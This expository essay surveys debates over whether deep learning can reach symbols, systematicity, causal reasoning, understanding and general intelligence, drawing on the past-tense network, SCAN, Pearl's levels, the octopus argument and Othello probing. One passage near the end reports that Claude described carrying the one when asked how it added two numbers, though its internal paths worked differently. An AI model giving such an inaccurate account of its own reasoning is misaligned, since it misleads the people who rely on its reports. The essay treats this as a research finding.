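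Scarce data still limits deep learning in several areas. Many of the world's languages have very little written text, and a company may have only a few records of the unusual cases it most wants a model to handle. Even English text is finite, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. The shortage is most obvious in robotics. In his Edge talk, Marcus contrasted Atari games, which a program can replay endlessly, with a household robot, which can't be allowed to put the cat in the dishwasher "even once".

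## Whether intelligence needs built-in rules and symbols

Pinker's doubts about neural networks go back to 1988, when he and the linguist Alan Prince criticized a small network that had learned to form the past tense of English verbs. Marcus, who later studied under Pinker, applied similar objections to AI. Pinker and Marcus both thought the human mind works partly with symbols, discrete tokens that explicit rules can combine and manipulate.

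In Nautilus, Marcus explains the idea with algebra. In x = y + 2, the letter y is a variable, and binding it to 12 makes x equal to 14. The rule also works for a number nobody has tried before, because it does not depend on how much that number resembles earlier examples. "Add -ed to the verb" is the same kind of rule, with "the verb" as its variable.

### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English often say "came" at first, then "comed" for a while, then "came" again. They can also form the past tense of an invented verb, such as "ricked" from "rick". Psychologists took this as evidence that children learn a rule and at first apply it too widely.

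*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) showed that a network without any explicit rule could go through the same stages. It had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and no hidden layer. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights.

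Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the irregular verbs at first, began adding regular endings to them after the new verbs were added, and slowly recovered.

The dip came from the network's learning rule, which changed the weights only when an output was wrong. After the new verbs were added, most errors came from regular verbs, so most corrections strengthened the regular pattern and overrode what the network had learned about the exceptions. Once the network got most regular verbs right, they caused few changes, and the corrections from irregular verbs could build up.

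The real test was on 86 verbs the network had never seen. It got more than 90 percent of the sound features right, and produced "wept" and "clung" as well as "weeped" and "clinged". It also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

### What Pinker and Prince objected to

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the network a tour de force but rejected it as an account of how people learn language. They counted failures on 24 of the 72 new regular verbs, or 33 percent. Rumelhart and McClelland had reported a better result from the same data, because the network could give several answers to one verb:

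| Strong responses to a new regular verb | Verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland emphasised that for 60 of the 66 verbs to which the network responded strongly, its strong responses included the correct past tense. They also noted that young children in a well-known experiment gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that children grow up, and that every adult knows the past tense of "soak", a verb for which the network had no strong response.

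Their main objection was that the network had no variable standing for "any verb". It learned only about particular sounds, so even after training on 336 regular verbs, it could fail to produce an answer for a new verb with an unfamiliar combination of sounds. A rule that applies to any verb, whatever its sounds, does not have this problem.

The network also could not tell apart words that sound the same. In the past tense, "ring" becomes "rang" and "wring" becomes "wrung", but both verbs gave the network identical inputs. For a similar reason, it could not account for why people say that a hockey player "high-sticked" an opponent, not "high-stuck". English speakers treat a verb made from a noun as regular, whatever it sounds like.

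Pinker and Prince also found that the network began to make mistakes like "comed" just when its designers raised the share of regular verbs in its training data from 20 to 80 percent. In records of real children's speech, about half the verbs were regular at every stage, and there was no such jump before the mistakes began. This is a strong objection to the claim that the network explained the stages of children's learning, though not to the claim that a network can learn the past tense.

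The objection about the missing variable is more general, but later networks have still learned regular verbs. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a recurrent network with an encoder and a decoder, much like those then used for translation, and it got nearly all regular verbs right that it had not seen in training. A year later, Maria Corkery and two colleagues found that networks of this kind did not reliably match people's judgments about invented verbs, and that their answers varied with the random starting weights.

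The evidence about people is mixed too. McClelland and Patterson argue that children learn the past tense gradually and are influenced by a verb's sound, whereas if they were learning a rule, they should master it suddenly and apply it regardless of sound. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won the debate.

### John loves Mary

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a broader argument, which applies to thought in general. Their own example was about John and "the girl", but it usually appears with Mary:

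1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is true of people in general, so it cannot be an accident and needs an explanation.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, the explanation is easy. Whoever has the parts and the means of combining them can have both thoughts.
4. A neural network does not have to represent thoughts in this way. It could have one pattern of activity for "John loves Mary" and an unrelated one for "Mary loves John", or none at all.
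5. Therefore the mind is not just a neural network. At most, a network is the machinery on which a system of symbols runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called the property in the first premise "systematicity". They compared a mind without it to a tourist with a phrase book who, unlike a native speaker, may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

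The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. A programmer can write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reply in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that such a program needs an extra rule to exclude the second sentence, while a network can reject it without anyone having designed it to. This reply preserves a weaker version of the argument, that symbols normally produce systematicity and networks do not.

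The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a system of symbols. They asked why all human minds are systematic, and a machine's systematic behaviour does not explain that. Someone who wants to build intelligent machines, however, may only need training to produce the behaviour reliably.

### Jump twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands and the actions they call for. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" means turning left and then walking. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

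| Commands held out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations that contain "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations that contain "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks practised "jump" on its own thousands of times and learned "twice" from commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who learns a new verb can immediately follow a command to do it twice, but the networks failed on nearly 99 percent of commands such as "jump twice".

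The networks managed "turn left" because left turns also occur in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so they had been trained to combine that action with others. In training, they had produced a jump only by itself. This resembles Marcus's experiment with binary numbers, in which networks that had never been trained to put a 1 in the last place did not do so when tested.

Lake and Baroni published a solution in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a transformer on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue one and "kiki" a green one, while "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three blue ones. The network has to work out what "kiki blicket" means. Memorising words did not help because their meanings changed between puzzles, and training rewarded the network for inferring the rules from examples.

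On new puzzles, the network gave the correct answer about as often as people did, a little over 80 percent of the time. It also made similar mistakes, because Lake and Baroni had included typical human errors in its training. The same method reduced errors on the SCAN test with "jump" to less than 1 percent. But the network got every command wrong in the test that required longer sequences of actions.

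Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that the test puzzles were less novel than they seemed. If one ignores which words and colours stand for what, 179 of the 200 combinations of rules had already occurred in training. The network also did badly on some puzzles, getting only 41 percent of the answers right on the worst one. There it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice", after seeing the word for "twice" only in an example that contained both. The worst of 200 puzzles is a poor guide to typical performance, but a learner that had fully grasped the idea of a rule should not find this one so hard.

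Goodale and Mascarenhas found in their own tests that the network had trouble with rules only slightly different from those in its training. Every training rule produced between two and eight discs, so a word meaning "repeat nine times" would already have been outside that range.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that people are not perfectly systematic either. Networks trained in this way predict people's varied answers better than purely symbolic models do, which supports them as models of human behaviour. But a person can apply "repeat nine times" without having practised it, so the comparison with people does not excuse this failure.

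### Systematicity in language models

Language models can solve SCAN without training on it. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave one of OpenAI's models 14 worked examples that split long commands into short ones and built the answer from the parts. The model got 99.7 percent of the long commands right, compared with 16 percent when the examples showed reasoning but didn't split the commands. But people designed the method, and the model wrote its answers in a shorthand that a small program expanded into the full list of actions.

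Other tests still found gaps like those in a phrase book. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79 percent of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time when given the parent. For instance, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

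The failure concerned facts stored in the model's weights. When the prompt stated the relationship, the model could usually answer in either direction. The result shows that training on a fact in one direction may not make it available in the other. This is not quite the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible in humans, because people also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall in reverse.

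There is evidence that language models learn something like variable binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models sentences such as "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." They found that the models mark each person and the matching country with related patterns of activity. When the researchers swapped these patterns, the models answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France.

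The models developed this mechanism without anyone building it in, because keeping track of who lives where helps to predict text. This suggests that intelligence may need something like symbols, as Marcus and Pinker argued, but that engineers do not have to supply them. It also leaves optimists with the dilemma that *Systematicity redux* describes. If networks are systematic because they implement symbols, they are not an alternative to symbols as an explanation of thought.

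### Hybrid systems

In a 2015 talk, Hinton compared the idea of reasoning with symbols to the belief that light needs an invisible substance called the aether to travel through. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that join a neural network to explicit symbolic machinery. Many of the most successful systems since then have been hybrids in this sense. In a July 2025 essay, Marcus argued that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had accidentally vindicated his approach by using tools such as code.

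Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as deep learning. If the term covers only what a network does without help, a model that runs a program has gone beyond deep learning. If it covers any system whose main abilities come from training a network, the program is just a tool, like a calculator in the hands of an engineer. Both descriptions fit the same systems:

| System | Why it supports Marcus | Why it supports his opponents |
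|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | An explicit search follows the rules of Go through possible sequences of moves | Trained networks choose which moves to examine and judge the positions |
| AlphaProof | A search builds proofs in Lean, which checks each step by fixed rules | A trained network proposes the steps |
| A model that runs code | An interpreter carries out the calculation exactly | The model works out what to calculate and writes the program |
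| A model that writes proofs for a checker | The checker guarantees that the proof is correct | The model finds and writes the whole proof |

AlphaProof was one of the two DeepMind systems that attempted the 2024 olympiad problems. For the hardest ones, it generated many variations of each problem, tried to prove them and trained further on the results. It used Lean to check which attempts had worked, so the checker helped it learn as well as verify the final proof.

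DeepMind and Marcus have described nearly the same program in opposite ways. DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned Go without human games, as a success for pure reinforcement learning. Marcus, writing in Nautilus, called AlphaGo a hybrid because of its tree search and argued that neither classical search nor deep learning alone would have been enough. Sutton counts search among the general methods that benefit from more computation, so he can agree that the program was a hybrid without agreeing that it needed much human knowledge.

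In a system that writes proofs for a checker, the network does most of the abstract reasoning, and the symbolic part checks that each step follows the rules. Marcus expected a different division of labour. In his 2018 essay in Nautilus, he thought deep learning would handle much of perception while symbols would play a vital role in abstract reasoning. He also expected machines to need a large database of common-sense facts in a form that explicit rules can use, and wrote that deep learning had no obvious way to take in a fact like "dogs have noses". Language models have since learned an enormous number of such facts from ordinary text.

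### Removing one part

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero without search, letting its network choose moves alone, which helps show what each part contributes. The table compares AlphaGo Zero, with and without search, to Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs before AlphaGo, which had no deep network.

| Player | Search | Deep network | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes | 5,185 |
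| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | Yes | 3,055 |
| Crazy Stone | Yes | No | 1,929 |

Marcus was right that the program needed both parts. Without the search, the network would be expected to beat the complete program only about once in 200,000 games. But the network alone was still far stronger than Crazy Stone, and nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

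Even this comparison overstates what the network achieved without search, because it removed the search only during play. In training, AlphaGo Zero's network had learned to imitate the moves that the search selected. A cleaner test would leave search out of training as well. One of the networks in the original AlphaGo came close, since it learned from human games and then from self-play without look-ahead. It won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a good search program, but was far below champion level.

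Whether hand-written rules can replace the network depends on the game. Such rules were enough for Deep Blue in chess, but nobody managed to write rules that judged Go positions well enough, and Go programs reached champion level only with trained networks.

OpenAI reports that o3 got 98.4 percent of the answers right on the 2025 AIME, an American maths contest, when it could run Python programs, and 88.9 percent when it could not. Its error rate was about seven times as high without Python, which supports Marcus's point about reliability. But o3 still solved most of the problems on its own, and Python helped only because the model wrote the programs.

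A proof checker matters more as proofs grow longer. If a model made one mistake in every million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 17 mistakes, and any of them might invalidate the proof. The checker finds such mistakes but does not suggest how to prove the theorem. Symbolic programs can also find proofs without a neural network, and in 1996 one of them settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. But such programs have rarely solved well-known open problems, whereas systems with trained networks solved many in 2026.

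Removing part of a system can show that the system needs it, but when two parts are both necessary, this method cannot show which contributes more. It can still test Marcus's stronger claim, that networks cannot reason reliably about abstract matters without built-in symbolic machinery. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same amount of computation, one with tools and one without, then test both on new problems of increasing length. If the model without tools made no more errors per step as the problems grew longer, it would have learned the rules from training. If it did well only up to the lengths used in training, the tools would have been supplying something that training had not.

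The results differ by task. The Gemini model that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without the proof checker Lean, so abstract reasoning at that level does not require one. But reasoning models that wrote out every move of the Tower of Hanoi failed at about eight disks, although a program of a few lines can solve the puzzle for any number.

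## Whether prediction from patterns can amount to understanding

A network can learn to combine words correctly without learning what any of them refer to. In his 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pinker said that deep learning systems were "in reality not all that deep", because most of them found statistical regularities without representing who did what to whom, or why.

Three kinds of evidence could show that a system does represent such things:

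- Behaviour: the system correctly answers questions about who did what, including questions about events unlike any in its training data.
- Internal representation: researchers find activity inside the network that stands for the situation, and when they change that activity, the answers change to match.
- Grounding: the system connects words with the things they stand for, for instance by pointing out the dog in a photograph.

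Grounding, representing relations and answering correctly can each occur without the others. A program that detects dogs has some grounding but may not represent who bit whom. A database of chess games records which piece captured which, but it cannot recognise a chess piece on a table. Correct answers may come from a shortcut. In most English sentences the first noun names whoever acted, so a system that used only this rule would usually identify the actor correctly but would get "The cat was chased by the dog" wrong.

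### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, made a more precise version of Pinker's complaint. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels:

1. Seeing: what does one observation suggest about another? For example, what does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
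2. Doing: what will happen if someone acts? Will taking aspirin cure my headache?
3. Imagining: what would have happened if someone had acted differently? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where x was observed, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability if someone brings x about. These can be very different when x and y share a hidden cause.

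Suppose 200 patients have the same illness, and half of them have it severely. Doctors prefer to give a certain drug to the severe cases, but the hospital's records don't show how ill each patient was.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All patients, as in the records | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

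In the records the drug looks harmful, although it raises the chance of recovery by ten points in both groups. If doctors gave it to everyone, the result would be

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

and if they gave it to nobody, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. A network trained on the records could learn the figures of 58 and 72 percent perfectly, and a million more records of the same kind would only confirm them. A randomised trial would reveal the true effect, because chance and not severity would decide who got the drug.

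If severity were recorded, an analyst could do the same calculation without a trial. But the analyst would have to know that severity influenced the treatment and not the other way round. Pearl points out that the analyst cannot confirm this from the data, since a diagram with arrows between all three variables is compatible with any set of records.

Even the trial cannot settle questions at the third level, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. If the drug saves 10 patients in 100 and harms none, then 60 of the 70 who recover with it would have recovered anyway, so the answer is probably yes (86 percent). If it instead saves 40 and prevents 30 others from recovering, only 30 of the 70 would have recovered anyway (43 percent). The trial results would be the same in both cases, with 70 patients in 100 recovering with the drug and 60 without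 it.

### Whether curve-fitting can climb the levels

Pearl inferred a limit on deep learning:

1. Answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one.
2. Deep learning fits its weights to passively observed data, which contain information only about the first level.
3. Therefore a deep network cannot answer questions about doing or imagining, however much data it has.

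Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting, because its developers also try to prevent overfitting. Pearl replied that the goal of training makes no difference if the system uses only the observed data.

The first premise is sound, but the second fails for language models, because text contains the results of experiments. A model can get the figures of 70 and 60 percent from a report of the drug trial, as most doctors do, without running a trial itself. Butkus and Kriegeskorte make the general point in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (2025) that data a system observes passively need not be observational data in Pearl's sense.

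Pearl has accepted much of this. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, interviewed him after he had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from a book they had written together. In the puzzle, a captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first soldier had held his fire? After several prompts, ChatGPT answered that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him. Pearl gave this answer an A+ and said it had made him reconsider his proof. But he still thought ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

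Zečević and colleagues similarly conjecture in *Causal Parrots* that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. But recitation cannot explain correct answers about systems that no text describes. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a transformer on data about invented systems of causes and effects. It could answer counterfactual questions about systems for which it had been trained on interventions but no counterfactuals, so it must have combined a general method with what it had learned about each system.

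Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four language models on problems in which two causes share an effect. Wet grass, for example, suggests either rain or a sprinkler, and learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, but GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude often came closer to the correct probabilities than people did.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that nearly all current language models are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". The proof applies only to systems that learn exclusively from observational data, and the paper treats text as such data without addressing the experiments that text reports.

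Some systems also act. In a table, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists bandit algorithms, which learn which option gives the best results by trying them, as the machine learning that belongs to the second level, and it lists none for the third. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning had reached "level one and three-fourths". He said a chess program can learn that one move works better than another but can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried. This is too pessimistic. MuZero learned to predict how moves change a game and used those predictions to compare sequences of moves it had never played. A language-model agent also carries out a small experiment when it changes one line of a program and runs it again.

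### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model cannot learn what words mean. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

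Small talk goes well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and cannot help. The argument behind the story is this:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form, such as sounds or letters, and something outside language that a speaker wants to communicate.
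2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out the relation.
4. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.
5. People constantly find new things to talk about, so such a system will eventually give itself away.

The last step makes Bender and Koller's argument easier to test than an older one by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Because Searle assumed perfect performance, no machine's performance could refute him. Bender and Koller predicted that a machine would fail, and when they tested GPT-2 on the bear emergency, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

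Later language models give sensible advice about bears and detailed plans for catapults, so the prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, but a network can also learn a general method, as GPT-3 did for many sums absent from its training text.

A system could behave well and still not know what its words refer to, so this failure does not refute the fourth step. Text preserves much of the structure of the world, which is another reason to doubt the third premise. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for example, recovered a rough world map from the internal activity of language models. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, but they would say that the octopus may know that coconuts are like mangoes and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile. That is true, but it matters more for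 a robot than for a system that only has to write a good plan.

Bender and Koller also restricted their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They agreed that photographs paired with text could teach a system part of what words mean. The network trained on one child's head-camera recordings did learn to connect the word "ball" with balls. Bender and Koller also said that a model trained on Java programs could never learn to run one. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Leading models now learn from images and the results of running code as well as from text, so the argument does not apply to them as it stands.

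In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its best-known name when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Most of their paper was about other problems, including the energy that large models use, prejudice in their training text, and readers' habit of seeing intentions behind fluent prose. The name suggests repetition, which is a poor description of Claude's contributions to the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. However, an original proof about prime numbers is no evidence that its author can connect words to physical things, such as by recognising a coconut.

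### The Othello board

A network's behaviour alone rarely shows whether it uses a model of the situation or a long list of correlations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. A move can therefore flip discs placed much earlier.

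The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3", and nothing in the data showed that there was a board. Training reduced the share of the network's suggested moves that were illegal from 93 percent to 0.01 percent. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

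The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicted the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the squares, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained transformer. This showed that the activity contained information about the board, but not that the transformer used it. To test that, the researchers altered the activity until the probe read one disc as having the other colour, and let the transformer continue. Its predictions now fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, which is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from something like a board.

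*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. A probe that only calculated weighted sums got about 75 percent of the squares right when it classified discs as black or white, but up to 99.6 percent when it classified them as "mine" or "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move or those of the opponent. Storing the board this way makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. But from the middle of the game onward, the network sometimes computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. It probably had other methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway.

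*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure, and takes the Othello results as evidence that language models can have one. A good world model should also help with new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello networks further on small sets of new problems whose answers depended only on the board, so two games that led to the same board should get the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for this consistency and one without pretraining scored 0.708, so pretraining on Othello had not helped. Networks of four other designs gained from pretraining, but none came close to 1.

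When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, many of the reconstructed boards were wrong but allowed exactly the right moves. The networks had learned the distinctions that matter for predicting the next move, but often not the others. A representation that researchers can find and manipulate may therefore be of little use to the network outside its original task.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

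Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that grows with their masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The same law explains falling apples and tides.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program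 found the correct law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that had received the true masses and positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without an accurate measure of distance it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

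Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it could use:

| Earlier positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Fit for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The figures measure how well a simple probe could read each quantity from the network's activity, where 1 is a perfect fit. The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given many positions, but when it was given only two, too few to show the whole curve, it computed the force, as Newton did. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to determine the next.

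This refutes the idea that a transformer trained on prediction can never represent the force behind the motion. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and a probe can detect only the quantities it is designed to test for. They also did not repeat Vafa's test of whether the network could apply its knowledge to new problems. The network that fitted ellipses was more accurate over long stretches, so training only on prediction does not favour Newton's deeper theory over Kepler's unless some of the tasks require Newton's.

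### Tracing a chain of reasoning

Othello and orbits are much simpler than language. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They broke its internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable topic, and followed how one feature influenced the next. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, although the word "Texas" does not appear in the sentence.

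The network also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which may reflect how often the two names occur together. It used a structured method and a shortcut side by side, as in the late stages of Othello. The researchers reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how common such chains of reasoning are.

This, together with the earlier finding that models keep track of whether Alice or Bob lives in France, is good evidence against extending Pinker's 2018 claim to later language models. These models represent some facts about who did what and use those representations to answer questions. Pinker had allowed that a suitably engineered network might do so.

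The same study showed why a model's own explanations are weak evidence of how it reached its answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

### Mitchell's case for better tests

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She recommends learning from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also cannot be tested the way adult humans are.

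One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A panel of experts declared its abilities genuine in 1904, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. Hans was reading people's faces to tell when to stop.

Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a more recent case. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced happily only in the helping scene, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group then disputed the new experiment, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference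 for the helper. Mitchell thinks that AI researchers too rarely challenge and retest each other's findings in this way, partly because conferences undervalue replication.

She proposes six principles, which Mitchell also published in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. Beware of the human tendency to see human traits in other things.
2. Look for other explanations of a success, and design experiments to rule them out.
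3. Vary the test to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Investigate how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish a lack of ability from an obstacle in the test.
6. Study errors, and publish negative results.

Li and colleagues followed several of these practices when they removed an opening move from the training games and altered the network's internal representation of the board. Most benchmark scores are reported without following any of them.

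Mitchell's group tested people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solvers also had to state the rule. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, and the models about 70 percent. The models' other rules were wrong, or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. The models received the colours as numbers, and some of their rules relied on the size of those numbers, which had nothing to do with the puzzle.

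This comparison is slightly unfair to the models. People saw colours, so the number codes could not have misled them, and a rule that fits all the examples is not wrong just because the puzzle's author intended another. Still, a system that relies on the codes would fail if someone numbered the colours differently. Accuracy scores can also understate a model's ability. When the models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions.

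Her criticism is strongest when a test is used to measure a broader ability, as when a medical exam is used to judge how well someone would treat patients. It applies less to results that are valuable in themselves, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose correctness wouldn't depend on how it was produced.

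## Whether "general intelligence" names a real target

Pinker also argues that deep learning can't lead toward general intelligence because there is no such thing. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, he called the concept "meaningless". He thought most definitions were either circular, like "smarter than humans in every way", which leaves "smarter" undefined, or mystical, because they describe a power to solve any problem.

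### Pinker's argument

Pinker offered a definition of intelligence of his own and drew his conclusion from it:

1. Intelligence is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment".
2. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal. A clever way to win a basketball game is a stupid way to lose one on purpose.
3. It also depends on the environment. A strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules.
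4. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so they have to come from outside the system, for instance from a designer or from natural selection.
5. No physical system knows all the laws of its world down to the last detail.
6. Therefore there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Engineers will build "better and better gadgets", not a machine that can do everything.

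This argument does not depend on deep learning being weak. Pinker admitted that GPT-3 could do things he had not expected of such a network. He doubted that larger versions would stop making silly mistakes, but said that even if they did, it would not show that they were approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Olympiad medals and proofs of famous conjectures therefore do not weaken the argument. But the argument also undermines Pinker's own 2019 claim that AI was nowhere near general intelligence, because if the term means nothing, no system can be near it or far from it.

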